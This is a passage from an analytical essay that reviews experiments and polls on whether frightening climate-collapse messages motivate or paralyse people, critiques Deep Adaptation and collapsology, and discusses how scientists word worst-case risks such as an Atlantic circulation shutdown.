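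Length explains much of the overall pattern. Four of the 11 texts clearly reduced planting, and all four were among the five that took longest. One was the letter to a future adult, which took almost six minutes and asked people to describe their own efforts to leave behind a healthy planet. Since this constructive exercise also reduced planting, despair is probably not the only reason.

When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for reading time, five of the texts increased planting and some still reduced it. This adjustment can't establish the texts' effects, because participants chose how long to spend reading, and slow readers may differ from fast ones in many ways.

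The team also considered whether people who had already supported a policy or agreed to share the tip felt that they had done enough. They thought this less likely, because people who did more of either also planted more trees. That is weak evidence, since keen people tend to do more of everything. Someone could plant more trees than most people but still fewer than she would have planted if she hadn't already agreed to share the tip.

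In *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025) followed up 3,055 of the original participants, from six of the countries, using a different task. Each person made 24 choices between resting for ten seconds, which earned a small donation to charity, and clicking boxes quickly for ten seconds, which earned a larger one, so nobody could save time by resting. The researchers set the number of clicks according to how fast each person could click. Half of the choices benefited a charity that reduces carbon emissions and half a charity that provides food.

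The control group worked harder for food than for the climate. People who had read the doom text showed no such preference. Relative to food, they chose to work for the climate about 3% more often than the control group did. This result does not fit well with the idea that the text made them feel helpless about the climate.

The evidence is fragile, however. The effect only just reached statistical significance, and it didn't appear in a second analysis in which Cutler and colleagues modelled how much effort deterred each person. They also excluded nearly half of the eligible participants, mostly for missing too many choices. Because they measured effort for the climate relative to effort for food, clicking less for the food charity would produce the same result as clicking more for the climate.

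### Political differences

In *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024) compared liberals and conservatives among 51,224 of the participants, from 60 countries. They split each country's sample at its midpoint into a more liberal and a more conservative half. In the control group, conservatives believed less in climate change, scoring 74 against 81 for liberals, and supported climate policy slightly less. But they planted about as many trees, averaging 5.1 against 5.0.

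The doom text reduced conservatives' support for climate policy and did not increase liberals' support. It reduced planting in both groups. Its effects on the two groups' policy support differed by only 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, and the statistical evidence for that difference is modest. With 11 texts tested at the usual 5% threshold, there is a roughly 40% chance that at least one would show such a difference by luck. The drop in policy support among doubters in the main analysis is consistent with the difference, but it comes from the same data, so it isn't independent evidence.

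Eight of the 11 texts reduced conservatives' tree planting, including some that did not rely on fear, such as one about successful protest movements and one that presented protecting the environment as patriotic. Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues suggest that conservatives may be less willing to plant trees when planting is presented as a climate measure. If so, an advertisement for a tree-planting scheme might appeal to them more if it focused on woodland and did not mention the climate.

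Liberals planted more trees after only one of the texts, a chart with the statement that 99% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing warming. It took about 12 seconds to read.

In a linked study, academics predicted the American results for belief and policy support better than the public did, but neither group predicted the effects on tree planting more accurately than simple rules such as assuming that nothing would work. Confident advice about which tone makes people act therefore deserves some suspicion, even from psychologists.

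### Imagining a bad future in the United States

*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 exercises with a control group among 7,624 American adults. Participants said how much more or less they intended to take each of 12 actions, such as flying, eating vegan meals, donating and volunteering.

In one exercise, participants imagined themselves living through a bad future caused by climate change that people could have prevented, and wrote about it. This raised their intentions to act more than any other exercise did, and it also increased fear, anger and their sense of risk. Writing a letter to a child they knew, for the child to read in 2050, had the second-largest effect on intentions, only slightly smaller, and also increased anger, hope and determination. Imagining a good future brought about by climate action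 didn't raise intentions significantly, whether participants pictured themselves or a fictional character in it.

This is probably the best recent evidence that fear can motivate people, though the results are surprising given fear-appeal theory. The bad-future exercise raised intentions without making people think that the actions would achieve more. Information about carbon footprints made people think the actions would achieve more but didn't change their intentions. Still, the exercise described a future that people could prevent, so they may have concluded that action was worthwhile even without seeing any numbers. A text that called the same future inevitable might have had quite a different effect.

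Sinclair and colleagues also found a way to increase sharing without a frightening text. People who wrote a comment on why a climate headline mattered to someone they knew were 16% more willing to share such headlines on social media, and their intentions to act did not fall. This increase was larger than the doom text's effect in the 63 countries, although the two experiments measured sharing differently.

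The researchers recorded only intentions, and someone who intends to fly less may still book a cheap flight. They also recruited only people who accepted that the climate is changing, and the sample had more liberals than conservatives. It therefore included few of the kind of people whose policy support fell after reading the doom text in the other experiment.

### The smaller studies behind the debate

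*Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, is one of the few experiments with explicitly apocalyptic wording, and critics of doom messages often cite it. Feinberg and Willer gave 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley, one of two versions of a newspaper-style article about global warming. Both versions began with the same facts, but one ended with devastation and possibly apocalyptic consequences, and the other with possible solutions. The dire version made students more sceptical about global warming, especially those who strongly believed that the world is just. Feinberg and Willer argue that a disaster that strikes innocent children contradicts this belief, and that some people protect the belief by doubting the disaster.

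In a second experiment, 45 volunteers unscrambled sentences that suggested either a just or an unjust world, then watched frightening climate videos. Those who had seen the just-world sentences became more sceptical of climate change and less willing to reduce their emissions. The samples were very small. With 45 people in two groups, an effect must be about d = 0.6 or larger to reach statistical significance, which is twice the average effect that Tannenbaum and colleagues found. Experiments this small tend to miss real effects and exaggerate the ones they detect.

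Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (2016). Their participants read either an optimistic message about recent progress in curbing carbon emissions or a pessimistic one. The optimistic message motivated people less than the pessimistic one because it made them less distressed and less worried about the risk. It also didn't make them feel more able to help.

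Both results could be right, because the two studies used different kinds of good news. Feinberg and Willer's hopeful article described solutions that people could still adopt, whereas Hornsey and Fielding's described progress already under way, which may have suggested that others were dealing with the problem.

In *Optimistic vs. pessimistic endings in climate change appeals* (2020), Brandi Morris and colleagues varied the ending of a climate story in three online experiments. Pessimistic endings aroused stronger emotions, which in turn raised people's sense of risk in the first experiment and their belief that action would make a difference in the other two. These effects through emotion were more common among moderates and conservatives, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that pessimistic messages mainly put conservatives off. However, people who believe that action would help may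 still not act.

Films are longer and more vivid than the messages tested in these experiments. In 2004, Thomas Lowe and colleagues surveyed British viewers before and after they saw *The Day After Tomorrow*, a newly released film in which a sudden ice age strikes the northern hemisphere. The film left viewers more concerned about climate change but less inclined to believe that it would cause extreme events. Many found it hard to separate the science from the fiction.

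*The Age of Stupid* (2009) comes closer to a collapse message, since it shows a world devastated by climate change in 2055. Rachel Howell surveyed British viewers before the film, just after it and again 10 to 14 weeks later. Concern, motivation and viewers' sense that they could help all rose at first, but the gains had disappeared by the last survey. Some viewers reported changing their behaviour. Howell had no control group, and people who choose to watch a climate film tend to be worried already, so her study is better evidence of how quickly the feelings fade than of what the film caused. *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* reports an experiment with climate fiction in the United Kingdom that measured donations as well as attitudes.

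*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* reports an experiment in which 10,527 people took part. One message described scientists' agreement that humans are changing the climate, and the other added that scientists also agree it is a crisis. The first message substantially corrected people's estimates of how far scientists agree (d = 0.47) and slightly strengthened their belief in climate change (d = 0.06 to 0.10), but it had no direct effect on support for public action. Adding "crisis" made the message no more or less effective. Most people have heard that word many times, so the result may not apply to more shocking claims.

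### Fear and dread

A British study tried to separate useful fear from harmful fear. In *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, Gradidge, Harvey and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people how strongly they felt each of ten emotions at that moment. People who felt more fear supported climate policy more, and those who felt more dread supported it less. Neither feeling predicted how many trees people planted. The researchers suggest that dread may be very intense fear, which would fit the old inverted-U theory that moderate fear motivates people more than weak or intense fear.

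The title claims more than the data can support. Nobody was assigned to feel fear or dread, and the questions were about feelings in general, so a participant's dread could have had nothing to do with climate change. Participants also reported their emotions at the end of the survey, after giving their views on policy and after reading one of the 11 texts from the larger project.

The opposite effects of fear and dread could also be a statistical artefact. The two emotions usually rise and fall together, so a regression that includes both has to estimate their separate effects from the few people who feel much more of one than the other. It can easily produce effects of opposite sign that don't appear in another sample. All ten emotions and gender together explained only about 5% of the differences in policy support. The distinction between fear and dread is worth testing in an experiment,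 but this result is too weak a basis for campaigners to try to write texts that frighten people without causing dread.

### What a short online experiment can miss

Nearly all of these experiments exposed people to a message once and measured the result within minutes. Outside the laboratory, people encounter such messages repeatedly over years, which could increase their concern or make them stop listening. A 15-minute survey also cannot detect any loss of trust when a deadline such as 2030 passes.

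The outcomes measured are also very different from the actions that matter most for emissions. Saying that one would share a tip takes no effort, and ticking numbers takes some but isn't much like voting, protesting or replacing a gas boiler. A frightened person might skip the tree task because she thinks planting trees is a trivial response to so large a threat, then join a campaign the following week. She would still score as less willing to help.

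Participants in online surveys also have to get through the text to finish the survey and, in many cases, to be paid. Someone who sees the same words on a phone can scroll past them, and fear-appeal theory predicts that people who feel helpless will avoid a frightening message. The experiments may therefore underestimate how many people such a message drives away. They may also underestimate how many it attracts, since alarming headlines get attention that calm ones would not.

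The largest gap is between a sad or frightening text and a claim that civilisation will end. Compare three messages:

- Societies could collapse if emissions keep rising, and cutting them would make that much less likely.
- Societies will collapse unless governments act within three years.
- Societies will collapse whatever anyone does.

Fear-appeal theory predicts very different reactions to these three messages, because the first tells readers they can still do something useful, the second that they can do so only for a short time, and the third that they can do nothing useful. The doom text, the bad-future exercise and the word "crisis" don't closely match any of the three. Feinberg and Willer's dire article is closer, but they tested it on fewer than 100 students. A good test would randomly assign people to read one of the three messages or a calm text of the same length, then check weeks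 later whether they had donated, joined a group or contacted a politician.

### Whether fear mobilises or paralyses

Those who think fear mobilises people can point to the increase in sharing in 63 countries, the American results on intentions, and the extra effort that Cutler and colleagues measured. Hornsey and Fielding's finding that good news about emissions reduced people's motivation also supports this view. Some activists report that fear brought them into the movement, but their accounts leave out people who felt the same fear and did not join.

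The view that frightening messages backfire rests on the smaller number of trees planted, the fall in policy support among doubters and conservatives, and Feinberg and Willer's two experiments. The tree-planting result is the weakest evidence, because lack of time explains much of the drop and a task in which time was not a factor gave the opposite result. The fall in policy support is more worrying for campaigners, because doubters are the people they most need to persuade.

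On balance, one frightening text makes people somewhat more willing to do easy things, such as sharing a post, and has small and inconsistent effects on anything that takes effort. The evidence doesn't support the claim that fear generally paralyses people. It gives even less support to the claim that a more frightening message, such as one that changes "millions of deaths" to "billions", produces a correspondingly larger response, because none of these experiments increased the severity of the threat step by step and measured what people then did.

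## How many people expect collapse, and what they do about it

Opinion polls give some idea of what people believe after years of hearing frightening messages, which an experiment with a single text can't show. But the share of people who seem to expect disaster ranges from 9% to more than 70%, depending on how the question is worded.

### "Humanity is doomed"

The best-known figure comes from *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. It asked, "Does climate change make you think any of the following?" and listed seven thoughts, including "humanity is doomed". For that thought, 55.7% answered yes, 40.7% no, and the rest preferred not to say. Yes answers were least common in Nigeria (42%) and Finland (43%) and most common in the Philippines (73%) and India (74%).

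The polling company Kantar recruited participants from online panels, whose members volunteer and earn points for completing surveys. It set quotas for age, gender and region, and the researchers weighted the answers to match national statistics. Participants didn't know the topic before they started, so worried people had no special reason to take part. They could still drop out once they saw the questions, and of the 15,543 who began, 10,000 finished. Participants also needed internet access and in some countries English, so the samples from India and Nigeria are probably better off than most young people there. The campaign group Avaaz paid for the survey and arranged the fieldwork but took no part in the analysis.

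The wording is a bigger problem than the sample. A thought that climate change "makes you think" may be a passing fear or a settled belief, and participants could not answer "possibly". All seven thoughts were negative. *Poll Questions*, the questionnaire published by Hickman, Marks and colleagues, shows that participants were first asked about their worry, 14 emotions and the effect of their feelings on daily life. Hickman and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no questions can encourage people to agree. But participants didn't agree with everything, as only 31% said that climate change made them feel optimistic.

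Other answers suggest that many participants did not mean "doomed" literally. Only 39% said climate change made them hesitant to have children, and 4% preferred not to say, so at least one in eight participants called humanity doomed but were not hesitant. In India, at least one in four did. Indians were far more likely than Finns to call humanity doomed, yet about equally likely to be hesitant about having children (41% and 42%).

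### "Civilisation as we know it"

*La France : patrie de la collapsologie ?* (Cassely and Fourquet, 2020) reports a poll by the French firm Ifop for the Jean Jaurès Foundation, a think tank. In October 2019, Ifop told about 1,000 adults in each of five countries that some people think "civilisation as we know it will collapse in the years to come", and asked whether they agreed. The share who agreed was 71% in Italy, 65% in France, 56% in Britain, 52% in the United States and 39% in Germany.

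The question did not specify a cause. Ifop asked those who agreed which cause was most likely, and in France 27% of them chose global warming and overconsumption, or about 18% of all French adults. A larger group, 32% of those who agreed, expected a gradual decline in living conditions rather than a sudden collapse. Most definitions would not count such a decline as a collapse. Another 15% chose uncontrolled migration, and 14% chose civil war and social tension.

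The causes people blamed varied with their politics. In the United States, 49% of the Democrats who expected a collapse blamed warming and overconsumption, compared with 16% of the Republicans. In France, supporters of the far-right National Rally were the only group to rank migration first among the causes.

Cassely and Fourquet treat agreement as a measure of general pessimism, and that seems right. In France, 50% of the well-off agreed, compared with 75% of people of modest means. Agreement was 39% among supporters of President Macron's party and 76% among those of the radical left. The French are also gloomy about their country in polls that don't mention collapse. In Ipsos' *Fractures françaises* (2025), 90% said France was in decline, though only 32% thought the decline irreversible.

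### Too late, or not enough

"Doomed" can mean that people can no longer prevent the worst or that they won't, and recent American polls measure these two beliefs separately. In YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful*, a poll of 1,126 adults in December 2025, only 9% said it was already too late to avoid the worst effects of climate change. Another 40% thought people could still avoid them, but only with drastic changes. A quarter thought climate change was very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction, more than the 16% who expected it to do them a large amount of harm in the next 50 years. The extinction question gave no date, so these answers don't contradict each other, but many people seem to have had a distant danger in mind.

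Far more Americans, about six in ten, say that countries will not do enough to avoid the worst effects of climate change, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026). Among Democrats, the share rose from 51% in 2022 to 69% in 2026. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that 87% of Democrats in the same poll supported more American climate policy. If the same people answered both questions, at least 56% of Democrats expected countries to do too little and still supported more climate policy.

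| Poll | Who answered | What they agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassely and Fourquet, 2019 | Adults in five countries | Civilisation as we know it will collapse in the years to come | 39–71% |
| Hickman and colleagues, 2021 | Ages 16–25 in ten countries | Climate change makes me think humanity is doomed | 56% |
| YouGov, 2025 | American adults | Climate change is likely to cause human extinction | 25% |
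| YouGov, 2025 | American adults | It is already too late to avoid the worst effects | 9% |
| Pew Research Center, 2026 | American adults | Countries will not do enough to avoid the worst effects | About 60% |

### Deep Adaptation

Some people have organised their lives around the expectation of collapse. The most influential text in English is *Deep adaptation* (Bendell, 2018), by Jem Bendell, then a professor of sustainability leadership at the University of Cumbria. In it, he invited readers to reassess their work and lives in the face of an "inevitable near term social collapse" due to climate change. An academic journal had asked for major changes, which he declined to make, so his institute published the paper itself. By his count, people downloaded it more than half a million times within a year.

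Bendell defines collapse as an uneven ending of people's normal sources of food, shelter, security, pleasure, identity and meaning. This is broader than losing the capacity to meet basic needs, since a society can feed and house people who have lost their sense of meaning. He proposes that people discuss what to keep (resilience), what to give up (relinquishment), what to bring back (restoration) and what to make peace with (reconciliation).

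His argument for collapse has three steps:

1. Recent data on Arctic ice, sea level and methane are consistent with non-linear change, meaning change that is not proportional to its cause.
2. Because feedbacks drive such changes, they will probably be unstoppable.
3. Uncontrollable warming will ruin harvests and bring hunger, migration, disease and war, and societies will collapse.

In *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation*, Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt (2020) disputed each step of the Deep Adaptation argument. They themselves belonged to Extinction Rebellion and other climate movements, and considered some form of collapse plausible if governments failed to act.

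They pointed out that non-linear change need not be unstoppable. A child's growth is non-linear, and extrapolating from a newborn's first months would greatly overestimate the child's adult height. Covid-19 spread exponentially at first, but social distancing slowed it. They also objected that climate models already include many feedbacks, so feedbacks are no reason to discard the models' results.

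Bendell had relied on the physicist Peter Wadhams, who calculated that losing the Arctic sea ice would add 50% to the warming from carbon dioxide. Nicholas and colleagues estimated that this increase would be about 0.4 °C, and cited a summary of the research in which ice-free summers add only about 0.15 °C. They also estimated that Arctic permafrost and seabed deposits release 2 to 10 million tonnes of methane a year, compared with around 100 million from fossil fuels. People therefore still control most of the warming.

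The third step is the weakest. Even if Bendell were right about ice and methane, he would have shown only that the world will get hotter. He describes hunger and violence vividly but doesn't explain why governments, trade and farming would all fail to cope within decades. One of the few routes to disaster he mentions is a chain of nuclear meltdowns, which Nicholas and colleagues traced to Guy McPherson, a retired ecologist who predicted in 2008 that civilisation would end by 2018.

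Bendell released a revised edition two weeks after the critique. He changed the text to say that he "believed" collapse to be inevitable, and stated that the paper "does not prove the inevitability" of it. He also acknowledged that non-linear change is not necessarily exponential and that some scientists expect less warming from the loss of Arctic ice than Wadhams does. But he kept his conclusion and added newer work on tipping points to support it. He now describes collapse as "likely, inevitable or already unfolding". These are three different claims, and evidence that collapse is likely would not show that it is inevitable.

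In openDemocracy's *Criticise Deep Adaptation?*, Bendell accused his critics of 26 misrepresentations. He wrote that he had not claimed the Arctic seabed was already releasing significant amounts of methane, and that he had called ambitious work on cutting emissions more critical than ever. He is right that he supported cutting emissions. But Nicholas and colleagues quote him as denying in the paper that there is any "effective" response, so readers could have concluded either that cutting emissions was critical or that it wouldn't work. He also doesn't provide the missing argument for collapse in his reply.

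*Deep Adaptation & its critics* (2020), a blog post by a scholar of religion, suggests that Deep Adaptation is a spiritual movement and that both sides therefore missed something by arguing only about evidence. That may explain why its followers stayed after the criticism, but it doesn't make the prediction more accurate.

### French collapsology

In France, Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens coined the word *collapsologie* in their 2015 book *Comment tout peut s'effondrer* ("How everything can collapse"). *Dossier Collapsologie*, a critical collection, quotes their definition of it as the interdisciplinary study of the collapse of industrial civilisation and what might follow. Yves Cochet, a former environment minister, is among its best-known supporters. The television channel Canal+ made a series about a sudden collapse in which supermarkets and petrol stations run out of supplies.

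Active followers of collapsology differ from the people who told Ifop they expected a collapse. Cassely and Fourquet cite a study of collapse forums on Facebook in which 60% of participants were men, 85% had been through higher education, and the average age was in the mid to late thirties. In the Ifop poll, French people without any qualifications were the most likely to expect a collapse (73%), though most of them had probably never heard of collapsology.

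Expecting a collapse can lead people to cooperate or to withdraw, depending partly on how far they trust others. Followers of Servigne emphasise mutual aid, and many take up organic gardening or move to an eco-village. Survivalists, who expect a similar breakdown, are more likely to pack an emergency bag and plan how to defend a refuge. Ifop asked French people who expected a collapse whether they would be able to rely only on themselves afterwards. Among those who had voted for the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen, 72% agreed, compared with 40% of those who had voted for the Socialist Benoît Hamon.

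### Action or resignation

Nicholas and colleagues argue that belief in inevitable collapse demotivates people, citing an analysis of surveys of more than 50,000 people in 48 nations. Respondents who thought climate change was dangerous were more likely to act and to accept paying for climate measures, while those who thought it was unstoppable were less likely to do either. But the analysis's definition of fatalism included feeling unable to make a difference, and people who feel powerless may well do less whether or not they expect society to collapse.

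In *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization* (2019), Jennifer Marlon and colleagues distinguished two forms of pessimism in a survey of about 1,300 Americans. People who doubted that others would do enough tended to support climate policy more and were more willing to take political action, while those who thought humans could not influence the outcome tended to do less. The pessimism that has grown among Democrats in the Pew poll is the first kind, doubt that others will do enough.

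Bendell rejects the charge of resignation and, in *Facts on Deep Adaptation* (2020), points to press reports that his paper inspired radical activists. Resilience's *Toward radical responses to polycrisis* (2022) mentions over 200 scholars who expected disruption and collapse and still signed a letter against corporate influence on climate policy. These examples show that people who expect collapse can still be activists, but not how many readers gave up quietly. Nicholas and colleagues grant that some people find the idea of collapse a relief and act on it. They also mention a protester who reportedly cited McPherson's predictions and, far from being resigned, helped disrupt the London Underground, which they give as an example of bad strategy.

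More studies have measured climate anxiety than expectations of collapse. Charles Ogunbode and colleagues surveyed 12,246 people in 32 countries for *Climate anxiety, wellbeing and pro-environmental action* (2022). According to *Scoping review*, a 2026 review of research on young people, 28% of Ogunbode's participants were very or extremely anxious about climate change. People who were more anxious reported more environmentally friendly behaviour in 24 of the countries, more activism in only 12, and worse mental wellbeing in 31.

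A study that follows the same people can at least show what came first. In *Climate change-related worry among Australian adolescents* (2022), Emma Sciberras and Julian Fernando used data on 2,244 Australians from the age of 10 or 11 to 18 or 19. By the end of that period, those who had stayed very worried throughout were more engaged with politics and the news, but they also had more symptoms of depression.

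Evidence on voting mostly concerns intentions. Eric Lewandowski and colleagues surveyed 15,793 Americans aged 16 to 25 for *Climate emotions, thoughts, and plans among US adolescents and young adults* (2024), and 73% said they were likely to vote for candidates who support aggressive climate action. Many young people who intend to vote do not, and this may also be true of those who expect the worst.

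In a YouGov poll, 15% of American adults and 26% of those under 30 said climate change had made them reconsider their decisions about having children. Their answers don't show what they decided. Hope Dillarstone and colleagues reviewed 13 studies with 10,788 participants in *Climate change, mental health, and reproductive decision-making* (2023). In 12 of the studies, people who were more concerned about the climate tended to view having children less favourably or want fewer.

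In *Are Environmental Concerns Deterring People from Having Children?* (2024), Ben Lockwood, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Andrew Oswald tracked actual births among childless people in Britain. They found that those with no commitment to a green lifestyle were about 60% more likely to go on to have a child than the most committed. But green habits are a poor measure of expecting collapse. Some of the committed may have avoided having children to limit their emissions, and others may simply have wanted a different kind of life.

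### Why the correlations can't settle it

Worry can lead people both to expect collapse and to take action. In the survey by Hickman and colleagues, the correlation between worry and the number of negative thoughts was 0.48, which is strong for a survey of this kind. An invented example shows how this could mislead. Suppose half of 1,000 people are worried about the climate, and that worried people are much more likely both to expect collapse and to be active:

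| | Expect collapse | Of these, active | Don't expect it | Of these, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 300 | 120 (40%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| Not worried | 50 | 2 (4%) | 450 | 45 (10%) |
| Everyone | 350 | 122 (35%) | 650 | 145 (22%) |

Overall, people who expect collapse are more active than those who don't (35% compared with 22%). But among equally worried people, those who expect collapse are less active. A researcher who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that the belief motivates people, even if it discourages them.

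Comparing equally worried people can hide part of the belief's effect, because the belief may make people worry and the worry may make them act. Action can also affect belief. An activist may lose hope after years of failed campaigns, and someone who doesn't want to give up flying may find it convenient to think that nothing will help. Following people over time helps show which came first, but it doesn't rule out a lasting trait, such as general anxiety, that affects both.

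### Whether the media cause the belief

There is little direct evidence on whether frightening texts lead readers to expect collapse. The experiments with such texts measured belief in climate change and support for policy instead. Ogunbode and colleagues found that people who saw more information about climate impacts were more anxious, but anxious people may also look for such information.

Cassely and Fourquet describe how collapsology spread through the French media from 2015, and especially from 2018. They believe the idea had become much more popular with the public. Without an earlier poll that used the same question, nobody can tell whether agreement rose. The many respondents who feared migration or gradual decline also can't have got those fears only from books about ecological collapse.

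Americans' pessimism about climate change has not simply risen with media coverage. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues, 2026) found that only 39% of Americans came across media coverage of global warming at least once a month, down from a peak of 57% in 2021 and 2022. Over roughly the same period, Democrats became much more pessimistic about whether countries would do enough. The coverage they did come across may have been bleaker, or they may have been reacting to the government's retreat from climate policy.

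Political loyalty may also matter more than the content of any message. Between May and December 2025, the share of Republicans who told YouGov that climate change was likely to seriously damage the world economy fell from 48% to 29%. The science hardly changed in those seven months, though YouGov did change the list of outcomes in the question, which could explain part of the fall.

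## Ways of stating a worst case so that it is understood

Readers' understanding of a climate risk depends as heavily on how scientists word it as poll answers about collapse depend on the wording of the question. Scientists and governments can describe a bad outcome in several ways without presenting it as a forecast, but any of these can still be misread.

### Likelihood words

IPCC authors describe probabilities with a fixed set of phrases. The scale for the 2007 assessment was:

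| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Over 99% |
| Very likely | Over 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% |
| About as likely as not | 33 to 66% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Under 1% |

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested how people understand the IPCC's probability phrases. They showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences from the 2007 report, a few of them reworded, and asked what probability the IPCC meant.

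Readers who saw only the words "very unlikely" gave a median estimate of 33%, more than three times the IPCC's upper limit of 10%. When the sentence also gave the numerical range, the median fell to 17%, which was still too high. For "very likely", the medians were 86% without the range and 90% with it. Readers therefore take a remote disaster to be more probable than the scientists meant and a near-certain change to be less probable.

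Some of the volunteers whose sentences contained only words could open the IPCC's table at any time. About half of them still gave a range for "very unlikely" that was entirely outside the IPCC's, as did about half of those without the table, so a scale in a footnote is evidently not enough. Budescu and others later repeated the test in 24 countries. According to Verma, Howgego and Padma, putting the numbers in brackets after the phrases raised the share of people who understood them correctly, but only from 27% to 40%. Budescu (2016) also advised the IPCC to narrow the printed range wherever the evidence allows, for example to "likely (65–75%)".

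Negative words such as "unlikely" can also suggest that scientists disagree or that no model supports an outcome. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, ran eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, British participants took "unlikely" and "there is a small possibility" to mean about the same probability, roughly 20%. But 48% thought that a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with other scientists, compared with 22% for "a small possibility". When asked to pick an "unlikely" sea-level rise from a graph, 60% chose a value that no model had produced, compared with 11% for "a small possibility".

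In another experiment, participants guessed how many of 100 climate scientists would agree with a statement about warming of 3 °C. The average guess was 42 when the statement called the warming "unlikely", 59 when it gave "a small probability" and 62 when it gave "a 10–33% probability". Together, the two research teams' results support using a phrase such as "a small chance (under 10%)", although neither team tested exactly that format.

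Likelihood terms such as "very likely" are more precise than "could", which can mean anything from 1% to 90%. But they don't show what the probability depends on, so a reader may think a hot outcome is very likely when it is very likely only in an improbable scenario.

### Warming levels

Much of the US National Climate Assessment reports impacts by warming level, which separates the effects of 3 °C of warming from the chance of reaching it. When the CMIP7 designers dropped the 8.5 pathways, only the estimated chance needed revising. Reporting impacts this way also makes it harder to dismiss a finding because of the emissions pathway behind it.

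A warming level doesn't specify when the world will reach it or what the world will be like by then. In the estimates by Carleton and colleagues, higher incomes and adaptation cut the extra deaths from the same warming by two-thirds. The speed of warming can matter too. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor* (2026) describes work at Utrecht University suggesting that the Atlantic Ocean's circulation may not fail at a fixed temperature, because its survival could depend on how fast the planet warms.

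Writers also need to include only effects that researchers have estimated for each temperature in such a table. Otherwise readers may connect unrelated columns, as they did with the actuaries' severity table.

### Storylines

*Storylines* (Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues, 2018) defines a storyline as a physically consistent account of how events unfolded in the past or could plausibly unfold in the future. The paper assigns it no probability in advance and says it is "not a prediction". It gives four reasons for using storylines: raising awareness of a risk, helping people plan for it, separating well-understood causes from uncertain ones, and exploring what is plausible beyond the usual model results.

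New York's subway is an example of the storyline approach. A 1995 report warned that a hurricane could flood the system, and later studies simulated particular storms. The city still opened a new station at South Ferry in 2009, for about $550 million, without substantial flood protection. Hurricane Sandy flooded it three years later, and it did not reopen until 2017. But the studies did influence emergency plans. Before Sandy arrived, transit staff removed signal equipment from tunnels that were likely to flood, which may have let most of the subway restart within a week instead of a month. This is mixed evidence for storylines, since the studies contributed to a cheap precaution but did not lead to an expensive one.

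The IPCC has a related category called "low-likelihood, high-impact" outcomes, for events that would have severe consequences and whose probability is low or not well known. The label is unfortunate because it covers both a well-established 1% chance and a chance nobody can estimate, which are very different. Like "unlikely", "low likelihood" can also lead people to think of reasons an event won't happen. When Juanchich and colleagues asked people to complete a sentence saying that the likelihood of a flood was low, 86% chose a reason why it would not happen.

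#### A shutdown of the Atlantic circulation

The standard example is the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south. Keating, in *Is global warming tipping key Atlantic ocean currents towards ‘collapse’?*, describes the research from which one can assemble a storyline:

1. Warmer water, more rain and meltwater from Greenland make the surface of the North Atlantic lighter, so less of it sinks.
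2. The weaker current brings less salt north, which makes the surface water lighter still.
3. Over as much as a century or more, the circulation winds down to a small fraction of its present strength.
4. North-western Europe gets colder although the planet as a whole is warmer. In one study with medium emissions, cold extremes approach −20 °C in London and −48 °C in Oslo. Tropical rain belts shift, and farmers stop growing crops across much of Britain.

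A government can use this storyline to ask whether its heating and food supplies would be enough in a shutdown, without deciding that the shutdown will happen. The storyline also corrects the common error that the circulation would fail almost instantly, as it does in the film *The Day After Tomorrow*. In 2024, about 19% of the articles Keating counted on the subject mentioned the film.

A storyline doesn't show how likely its events are, and a vivid one can make them seem more probable than they are, as Morgan and Keith warned about emissions scenarios. Readers will look for the odds elsewhere, and the estimates they find for the Atlantic circulation will contradict each other.

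#### The estimates

In 2021 the IPCC had medium confidence that the Atlantic overturning circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100, where "abruptly" means within about 30 years. A study of 34 climate models, published in *Nature* in February 2025, concluded that a collapse this century was unlikely, because in the models winds over the Southern Ocean kept pulling deep water to the surface.

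That August, Drijfhout and colleagues (2025), in *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse*, looked at simulations that continue beyond 2100. The Guardian, quoted on skybrian's page of links, reported that the circulation shut down in 70% of runs with high emissions, 37% with intermediate emissions and 25% with low emissions. Keating gives 67%, 30% and 25%. The difference may exist because the paper originally contained two inconsistent sets of figures, which a *Corrigendum* by Drijfhout, Angevaare and colleagues (2025) corrected. These figures are shares of model runs, and they equal the probability of a shutdown only if the models represent the real ocean well. According to PIK, the Potsdam Institute, the models leave out meltwater from Greenland.

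In April 2026 Valentin Portmann and colleagues estimated how much the circulation would weaken under SSP2-4.5, a medium pathway. Earlier model results had given 32% by the end of the century, plus or minus 37 percentage points. The team compared several ways of giving more weight to the models that best match observations and used the one with the smallest error, according to climatetippingpoints.info's *News Explainer* (2026). The new estimate was 51%, plus or minus 8 points.

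Halving the circulation would be very serious, but it wouldn't be a shutdown. The average flow measured since 2004 is about 17 million cubic metres per second. Half of that is 8.5 million, and modellers often call the circulation collapsed when it falls below 6 million. However, René van Westen, a co-author of the August 2025 study, points out that a circulation still running at 12 million in 2100 could already be past the point of no return.

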